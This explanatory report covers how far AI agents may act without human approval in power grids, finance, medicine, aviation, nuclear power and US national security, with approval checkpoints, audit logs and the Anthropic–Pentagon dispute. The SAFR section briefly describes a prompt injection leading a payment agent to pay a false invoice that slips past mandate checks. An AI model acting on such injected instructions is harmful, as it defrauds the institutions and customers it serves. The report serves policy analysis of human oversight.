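Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system. He reports how fast it works but not how often it misses problems, although he says an audience member asked how to test for missed problems. People still review the requests, so the eight minutes do not replace the 40 hours.

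CAISO introduced the agents cautiously. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that operators tested four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO said it expected AI suggestions to "remain advisory".

The American utility Duke Energy keeps its agents further from live control. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, it uses them for parts of its interconnection studies, which assess how connecting a new project would affect the grid. AWS, which supplies the agents, says data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours. Conventional simulation software does the calculations, and engineers make the final decisions.

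Researchers have tested agents that come closer to operating equipment. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents an assistant for a transmission control room. The language model chooses which tools to use, but every number shown to the operator must come from conventional software. The system holds any proposed action that would change something until a person approves it, then issues a single-use permission. The researchers checked compliance using the system's audit records rather than the model's own account. This design implements much of the December advice in software, but the approver must still judge whether the action is sensible.

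In other experiments, the agent acts without approval in a simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses a fault, changes generator settings or switches lines, and then recalculates the grid's condition to see whether the repair worked. It repeats this cycle for up to 50 rounds, stopping once the grid is secure. The researchers tried it on 39 failures in three small model grids. A real operator cannot use trial and error this freely, because a bad attempt could cut off customers.

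*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports tests in which agents read a series of factory events and generated control commands, which the researchers compared with the correct commands in 100 cases. Tests of this size can show whether an idea works but not establish that it is safe. Even if an agent got all 100 cases right, and the cases were independent, its true error rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At one dosing decision an hour, that rate would mean about 263 wrong decisions a year.

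Agents remain rare in industrial cyber security. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which 5.0% of respondents had such agents in production and 16.2% were running a trial. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. An operator that has not done this cannot know whether it is following the agencies' advice on safety decisions. Nozomi sells operational technology (OT) security products and co-sponsored the survey.

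### The case for more autonomy

Operators' main argument for relying more on AI is that the work is becoming too much for staff to handle. According to Khuhro, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, says control-room staff face more data and scenarios, often with less experience of novel conditions. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory argues that operators examine only a handful of possible grid scenarios when there may be billions, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

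ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that real-time operations require quick responses and that AI can help staff make faster, better-informed decisions. Small water utilities are also short of staff. John Watters of the security company iCounter, quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, describes a utility where one person looks after everything from email to the plant's controllers.

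Most of these arguments support giving operators better advice more than they support letting AI control the grid without them. ERCOT writes about decision support, and Singhvi's institute wants to keep a human in the loop and preserve manual control. An agent could examine thousands of scenarios overnight without having permission to switch any power lines.

The demand for speed is harder to answer, since a person may be too slow to approve each action. CISA and its partners partly address it in the December principles, where they point out that AI may itself be too slow for some control tasks and that its errors can spread before staff notice. Conventional automation already handles many responses that cannot wait for a person. The case for an agent is strongest when a situation is too unusual for fixed rules and too urgent for human review, but a model's training data is least likely to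 help in those situations.

Greater autonomy could cause trouble even if each operator's AI works well by itself. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the grid's overall performance began to slip as researchers gradually increased the number of operators using AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected moves. Simulations cannot establish that a real grid would behave this way, but a utility that tested only its own agent could miss the risk. The December principles are addressed to individual owners and operators, but neighbouring operators would need to test their systems together to catch this problem.

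## Rules in finance, medicine, aviation and nuclear power

The December principles let grid operators decide how far to trust an agent. Banks, medical device makers, airlines and reactor operators have less freedom, because their regulators can fine them or withdraw their licences. Many of the rules in these sectors are older than AI agents, but they still affect whether an agent may act without human approval, which functions it may not perform and who is responsible for an error.

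### When a bank's agent needs approval

Financial regulators and standard-setters published several texts on AI agents in 2025 and 2026. They generally let a firm decide which actions need approval if it can justify the decision.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, issued its final guidance on AI in October 2026. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB wants clear, risk-based criteria for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also wants closer oversight of important or risky uses, and of systems that are more autonomous, more complex or harder to explain. For example, a bank might let its agent pay a regular supplier's monthly invoice but require approval for the first payment to a new supplier. The FSB cannot impose its guidance on banks,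 so it binds them only where a national regulator turns it into a rule.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after a consultation in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, among others, commented on them in its *Response to Consultation*. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", warning instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change matters because managers rely on employees' common sense to fill the gaps in a goal. Greg Ruppert of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, similarly writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision depends on.

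Comparing agents with employees can still help set an upper limit on an agent's freedom to act. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why anyone would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Menon now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network and was not speaking for a regulator. A human manager's limits may be too loose for an agent, which could repeat a bad trade hundreds of times before a person placed a second one.

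MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should consider how much autonomy they have given a system and what would happen if it performed badly. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that a basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough when staff use AI to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings. Using AI for credit decisions or insurance underwriting requires more scrutiny and stronger controls.

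MAS is more permissive than the Five Eyes agencies, which limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That limit would exclude deciding who gets a loan, whereas MAS accepts AI in such work and asks for controls in proportion to the risk. The difference may reflect their responsibilities, since a cyber security agency mainly looks at what an attacker could do with an agent, while MAS also wants banks to benefit from the technology.

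The first part of MAS's AI risk management guidelines takes effect on 7 October 2027 and the second a year later, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first part covers governance, risk assessment and an inventory of AI uses, and the second covers testing, monitoring and human control. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

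### A checkpoint between the decision and the payment

In July 2026 MAS published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with banks and financial technology companies to enforce limits on agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on. The framework is for agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or settle insurance claims, rather than those that only make recommendations.

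Suppose a company's agent proposes to pay a supplier $20,000. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the payment with the institution's controls and risk thresholds. A component called the disposition engine then approves the payment automatically, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it go ahead while flagging it for monitoring. An audit log records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome in a form that reveals tampering.

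An institution can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that the agent produces a record before each proposed action. It can also install a gateway that intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway does not rely on the agent to declare what it is about to do, but protects only the routes that pass through it.

Either way, the institution sets the approval rules, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. But the checkpoint mainly tests whether an action fits the agent's mandate, not whether it is sensible. If a prompt injection led the agent to pay a false invoice, the payment might pass because the amount and recipient looked normal.

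SAFR allows some actions without approval. According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, the industry has applied it to agents that execute routine transactions within predefined mandates. Companies including Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC contributed examples. However, banks are not required to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance.

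FINRA likewise lets firms decide whether to require human approval. Ruppert writes that brokers have begun to explore uses such as agents that analyse the market, devise a strategy and execute trades under "varying levels of human oversight". He lists acting without human validation and approval as a risk but does not prohibit it, and he states that his article creates no new legal requirements. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's annual report as expecting at least some human oversight or modified quality checks when brokers use generative AI. For agents in particular, FINRA lists only measures that firms "may want to consider".

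### Who answers for a bank's agent

The financial regulators are firmer about responsibility. MAS holds an institution accountable for AI in its services even if another company built or operates the system. The Straits Times reports that each institution's inventory should include the people accountable for its AI. The Business Times reports that a bank should consider restricting, suspending or replacing an outside service if it cannot bring the risk within its own limits.

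These are supervisory expectations, not law. Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses how risky an institution is. MAS also inspects banks repeatedly, so a bank has more reason to follow the guidelines than a private company has to follow the Five Eyes advice.

American brokers have a binding duty of supervision that covers their use of AI agents. FINRA's *GenAI* explains that the organisation's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. A broker whose agent made unsuitable trades could therefore face action for poor supervision, and the lack of a rule mentioning agents would not be a defence.

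Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a New York conference that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". He wants accountable people to examine models and their results, and expects this to matter more as systems become more autonomous, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

Britain goes further in holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A separate Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in the industry, began reviewing whether such rules were adequate for advanced AI.

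The resulting Mills Review found the overall framework sound. It did not recommend an AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, although the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to remain unchanged, apart from some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA said that relying on the two regimes had helped it keep pace.

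TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review considered the Senior Managers Regime robust for less autonomous uses of AI, which the review calls the Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes, but saw difficulties as systems become more opaque and people delegate more to them. A manager can be responsible for deciding to use an agent, setting its limits and monitoring the results, but it is harder to work out what "reasonable steps" means when nobody in the firm could have predicted a particular decision. If regulators interpret the phrase generously, there may be no individual accountable to customers for the worst failures, while a strict interpretation might discourage managers from approving any agent.

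The Bank of England supervises large banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority. In its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk, the authority says it expects banks that use approved internal models to have independent staff validate their models and to put a senior manager in charge of the overall framework. A language model that helps a bank make decisions could fall under these expectations, but validation is harder when an agent combines the model with tools and chooses its own sequence of steps.

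When an AI agent makes a payment, it can be unclear whether the customer is responsible for it. British payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If a customer tells a shopping agent to find a cheap flight and it books the wrong date, the customer authorised the agent but perhaps not the purchase. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether the rules need to change for payments that agents initiate.

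### Medicine: permission for a particular device

An agent that treats patients usually needs permission before it goes on sale. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most moderate- and high-risk devices before companies can sell them. The manufacturer must state the device's purpose and provide evidence that it is safe and effective for that purpose.

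American law makes an exception for some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. An agent that suggests a drug dose and explains its reasons might qualify, but one that sends the dose directly to an infusion pump would not, because it acts instead of advising.

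The FDA does not require a person to approve every decision. In 2016 it approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which automatically adjusts a diabetic patient's background insulin using readings from a glucose sensor. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens images of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Both do a narrow job that the manufacturer could test in advance. Neither is an agent built on a language model, and their approval does not extend to a general-purpose agent that can order tests, read notes and change several drugs.

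Updates are a particular problem for such an agent. If it is built on another firm's language model, a new version of that model may answer differently. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer would struggle to write a plan for an outside supplier's next model if it doesn't know what will change.

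In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers must show that their products meet the requirements, and an independent approved body assesses higher-risk devices. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, where companies and regulators work through problems in producing evidence about new AI devices.

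In both countries the manufacturer is responsible for the product, while doctors and hospitals can be responsible for how they use it. This division could be hard to apply if a hospital connects an approved device to tools that the manufacturer never tested.

### Aviation: certification stops at human-AI teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides work and authority between people and machines. At level 1, the AI assists a person by improving what they can perceive or helping them choose an action. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. The AI may carry out decisions and actions, but the person supervises it and can take over. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the AI decides and acts with little or no human supervision.

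EASA's 2024 concept paper gives detailed guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. The agency's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, proposed in November 2025, cover the same two levels. A manufacturer that wants to certify a level 3 system therefore has no agreed set of evidence to work towards. Because an aircraft cannot enter ordinary service without certification, this gap has a similar practical effect to a ban on a particular function.

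Regulators already accept some automation that operates without human control. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a small aircraft with Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland uses conventional software, so engineers can trace its behaviour to written requirements and test each one. Much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training data, which makes it harder to verify in this way.

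In aviation, responsibility stays with people and companies. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority on, an aircraft's operation. The manufacturer is responsible for the aircraft's design, and the airline is responsible for how it runs its flights. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA advises against personifying AI and wants responsibility to remain with humans. An AI agent that answers an airline's passenger emails is outside aircraft certification, but one that changed a flight plan would affect work that qualified people are responsible for.

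### Nuclear power: a licensed operator at the controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets one of the clearest limits on who may act. Its rules for conventional power reactors allow only licensed operators and senior operators, and trainees under supervision, to manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the nuclear reaction. A licensed person must also be present at the controls whenever the reactor is operating.

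An agent cannot hold an operator's licence, so a utility could not simply replace the operator with one. But the rule does not bar automatic equipment, and reactors already have conventional protection systems that shut them down without waiting for approval. A utility might argue that an AI controller was part of the plant's equipment rather than a substitute for the operator. It would then have to convince the NRC that the design was safe, which would be hard if it could not estimate how often the controller would fail.

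The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy, from machines that assist human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention. In 2024 the NRC published a joint paper on AI with Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The three regulators say the scrutiny a system needs should depend on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. They also recommend applying established nuclear safety principles and designing a plant so that it stays safe if the AI fails. The paper provides shared considerations for developers and creates no new legal requirements.

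In nuclear power, binding duties come from each country's licensing system. A British nuclear site licence requires the company to use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that may affect safety, and to justify its operations in a safety case. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies people for certain control-room positions. An agent that searches maintenance records could fit into either system fairly easily because staff can check its findings. Giving an agent control of the reactor would require a different safety case and probably a new understanding of the operator's job.

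### Why the sectors differ

Financial regulators can allow more experimentation than medical regulators because a firm can often reverse a trade or compensate a customer, whereas a hospital cannot compensate a patient in any comparable way for a fatal dose. However, a family that loses its savings may also suffer lasting harm, and a large trading error can cause a firm to fail.

An established bank can usually introduce a new agent without its regulator's prior approval, and the regulator examines the controls later. This allows faster adoption, but customers may suffer the first failures. Medical device and aircraft manufacturers have to produce their evidence beforehand, which catches some failures earlier but makes frequent updates harder.

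The responsible person's duties also differ between these fields. A senior bank manager can meet their duty by setting sensible limits and making sure someone monitors them, without ever seeing an individual trade. A pilot or reactor operator has to be present and able to act. Replacing the person on duty with an agent therefore conflicts more directly with aviation and nuclear rules than automating a trading desk does with financial rules.

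| Sector | May an agent act without approval? | What is closed to it? | Who answers for an error? | Is the rule binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes, within limits set by the firm | No function by name in the main texts on agents | The firm; in Britain, senior managers too | General duties are binding; most advice on agents is not |
| Medicine | Only if the device has permission for that use | Diagnosis or treatment beyond the permitted use | Manufacturer for the product; clinicians and hospitals for its use | Yes |
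| Aviation | EASA's detailed guidance stops at supervised AI | Level 3 AI, in practice | Manufacturer, airline and pilot in command | Certification is binding; the concept paper is not |
| Nuclear power | Not in place of a licensed operator at a conventional US reactor | Manipulating that reactor's controls as its operator | The licensed company; operators for their own duties | Licence rules are binding; the joint paper is not |

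### A trade and a drug dose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers both this rule and generative AI. Suppose a broker's AI agent may buy shares for a client in orders of up to $50,000, but it adds a zero to the number of shares and submits an order for $400,000. The broker's system would reject the order before it reached the market. The broker must set the limits, but no person has to approve each trade.

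The agent then buys $40,000 of the wrong company's shares, and the order goes through because it is within the limit. If the price falls by 2% before the broker notices, selling the shares leaves a loss of $800 plus trading costs, which the broker can repay. But if the agent makes the same mistake 500 times, the loss becomes $400,000. The broker therefore also needs a limit on total purchases and a way to stop the agent.

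Automated trading software caused large losses before language models existed. In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for violating the Market Access Rule. Knight's executives could see exactly which shares the firm had bought, but it could not recover the money by selling them.

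Suppose a hospital agent controls an insulin pump. A patient needs 2 units an hour, and the agent sets the pump to 20. By the time a nurse notices 30 minutes later, the patient has received 10 units instead of 1. The nurse can stop the pump and give the patient sugar, but cannot remove the extra insulin. Severe low blood sugar can cause seizures, brain damage or death.

A maximum dose set in the pump would prevent some of these errors, much as the order limit does for the broker. It would not stop a dose that is normal for most patients but dangerous for the one receiving it. The manufacturer would therefore have to show the FDA, before selling the system, that it adjusts insulin safely for the patients it is meant to treat. Medtronic did this for a controller designed for a narrow task. A company that wanted a language model to set the dose would need comparable evidence for its own system,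 including evidence of how it behaves when a sensor fails or a patient's record is wrong.

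## United States rules for military and intelligence use

Presidents set most of the rules for how the US military and intelligence agencies use AI. They do this in memoranda, which bind officials until a later president withdraws them. In June 2026, President Trump withdrew the Biden administration's rules, which had prohibited nine uses of AI, and issued a memorandum that names far fewer prohibited uses. Neither text mentions AI agents, but both were written for AI in national security systems generally, which includes agents.

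### Nine prohibited uses in the 2024 framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued with it, prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
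- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar trait;
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of staff who consent;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
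- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

The framework bound officials but gave outsiders no right to enforce it. Two of its prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and three others allowed the restricted use if an agency met certain conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate casualties if trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system.

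The phrase "intent or purpose" excluded accidental results. If an agent that screened visa applicants happened to treat members of one religion worse, the agency would not have used it for the purpose of discriminating. A separate part of the framework required agencies to check important systems for such bias.

The prohibitions on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons had no exceptions, but an agent could recommend that an official refuse an asylum claim, as long as the official made the final decision.

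### High-impact uses, waivers and inventories

The framework allowed a second group of uses, called high-impact, under certain conditions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework applied the term to a whole use of AI, whereas the Five Eyes agencies use a similar term for single actions, such as deleting a critical record.

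Agencies had to presume that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced decisions such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, determining immigration status, or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action. The list also covered some work with chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and the use of AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. One entry, which came close to describing an agent, covered malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risks the software spreading by itself or damaging critical infrastructure. Autonomous weapons came under a separate Pentagon directive.

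An intelligence agency that wanted an AI agent to search travel records and flag possible terrorists would first have to write down the agent's purpose, likely benefits, risks and data quality, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It would then test the agent in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Officers using the agent would need training in how it fails and in the danger of trusting it too readily. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it.

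Only the agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these risk-management steps. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The officer had to explain in writing why the step would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to report the waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. No official could use this procedure to waive any of the nine prohibitions, so the agent still could not flag people solely because they had attended a protest.

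Each agency also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers, with the risks of each and how the agency managed them. The public would see much less, since the framework required unclassified totals of the waivers granted and still active, which would show how many waivers an agency had but not what they were for. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to report on their oversight at least once a year and publish as much as secrecy rules allowed.

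Agencies had 180 days to start following the risk practices. That period ended in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, so the practices were in force for at most about 14 months before he withdrew them. The framework's text does not show whether agencies followed the practices.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders agencies to speed up their use of AI, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they can quickly bring in models from several suppliers. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting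 their models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security work, the same deadline as for faster purchasing. The memorandum requires rigorous testing in the meantime, but an agency could buy a new model before the standard methods were ready.

The memorandum's only explicit prohibitions bar agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban adds a presidential order to existing legal limits, but it does not make any lawful form of surveillance unlawful. None of the nine prohibitions of 2024 covered ideological bias, and the memorandum does not define the term.

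Commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level of command for respecting civil liberties, so an officer cannot blame the software if an AI agent searches Americans' messages without authority. The 2024 framework also assigned responsibility to named officials, but it set out what they had to do before using a system, while the June memorandum leaves most of those steps to later policies.

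The AI must also be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require a person to approve an action beforehand. An agent that changed a supply convoy's schedule could meet it if an officer could see the change and reverse it. The definition gives less protection against an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending an informant's name to the wrong government. The Five Eyes guidance, which the NSA helped write a month earlier, recommends human approval before high-impact actions.

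In the memorandum, control also means that no company or adversary can disable a system, degrade it, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must ensure this through contracts or other means. As far as the law permits, they must also seek to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted in ways inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception to keep such a contract for up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The waivers available in 2024 instead let agencies skip safety steps.

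### The policy due in September

The memorandum told the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and management, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting and implementation requirements, by 3 September. A classified annex to the memorandum was due the same day. No text of the policy appears to be public, so its requirements for agents are not publicly known. The two bodies may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it.

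One clue to the policy's likely content is that the White House wanted it to match the rules for other government systems "to the extent appropriate", and named OMB memorandum M-25-21 as an example. That memorandum, from April 2025, requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. If the drafters followed it closely, much of the 2024 procedure would return. But the qualification let them leave out anything they considered unsuitable for military or intelligence work.

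In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the handling of classified information, issued a notice on using such information with AI tools. ISOO (2026) wrote that AI's capabilities should come with "clear, responsible guardrails". The notice is about protecting information, so it would affect which documents an agent could read more than what the agent could do with them.

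Congress has also legislated through the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, in which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many promote faster adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for its use. One creates a committee of senior officials to work out policy on future AI. A president cannot repeal these requirements by memorandum, but the Pentagon still decides most of what the required standards contain.

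### Which of the nine prohibitions survive

The June memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework but almost certainly rescinds it too, because the framework existed to carry out part of NSM-25. The table compares each old prohibition with the new memorandum.

| Prohibited in 2024 | In the June 2026 memorandum | Position in public text |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance | Partly an explicit ban; otherwise constitutional law |
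| Unlawfully suppressing speech or the right to a lawyer | Ban on censoring free speech | Speech has an explicit ban; the right to a lawyer rests on general law |
| Unlawful discrimination | General duty to respect civil liberties | Rests on general law |
| Inferring emotions without good reason | Nothing specific | Cannot be traced |
| Inferring religion, politics and similar traits from biometrics alone | Nothing specific | Cannot be traced |
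| Estimating casualties without testing and trained oversight | General duty to test AI | Rests on the law of war and general testing duties |
| Making final immigration decisions | Nothing specific | Rests on immigration law, if anywhere |
| Issuing AI-only intelligence without a warning | Nothing specific | Cannot be traced |
| Removing the human from nuclear decisions | Nothing specific | Absent here; nuclear policy is separate |

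General law replaces the framework better in some cases than in others. An agency that uses AI to discriminate unlawfully is still breaking the law, as it would have been in 2024. Immigration is less certain. Statutes assign decisions to officials and immigration judges, which gives an applicant grounds to object if software makes the final decision, but a court would now have to settle the question, which an explicit rule in the framework had covered.

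The prohibitions that cannot be traced mostly dealt with unreliable inferences. An agency might now use an agent to rate travellers' emotions from video, or guess their politics from their faces, without violating any explicit ban in the memorandum. It would still have to comply with privacy law and the general requirement that AI be reliable. A 2015 directive on analytic standards requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, which could lead them to disclose that a report came from AI, but it does not replace a rule written for that purpose. An agency may have kept an old prohibition in its internal policy, or the government may have restored one in the classified annex.

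The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* defends the change. It describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. It argues that troops need the best available AI and need to know it will work during a conflict. The June memorandum adds that rival countries use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

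A supporter could also argue that much of the old list was redundant, because unlawful acts remain unlawful without it. That is fair for discrimination and the suppression of speech, but it does not explain why the rule on AI-only intelligence was dropped. That rule mainly required a warning label and would have caused little delay. The complaint about ideology also fits poorly with the rules on casualty estimates.

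The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, takes the opposite view. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law. The comparison above supports part of this charge, since the new text repeats the principles but drops most of the specific limits. EPIC published its criticism four days after the signing, when the governance policy was still three months away. The criticism would be somewhat weaker if that policy restored the testing and oversight rules, but this is hard to judge while the policy's text is not public.

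### Anthropic's two limits

The memorandum raised concerns about suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, versions of the models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

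The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it considered the model too unreliable for a use where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations, and he repeatedly offered to help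 the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the military, not a company, decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

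Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had also demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call the company for permission for an exception to one of its limits. Waiting for a supplier's answer during an operation could lead to deaths. But the exceptions concerned only the two prohibited uses, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

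### The government's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products for security reasons. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

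Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

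Within days, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

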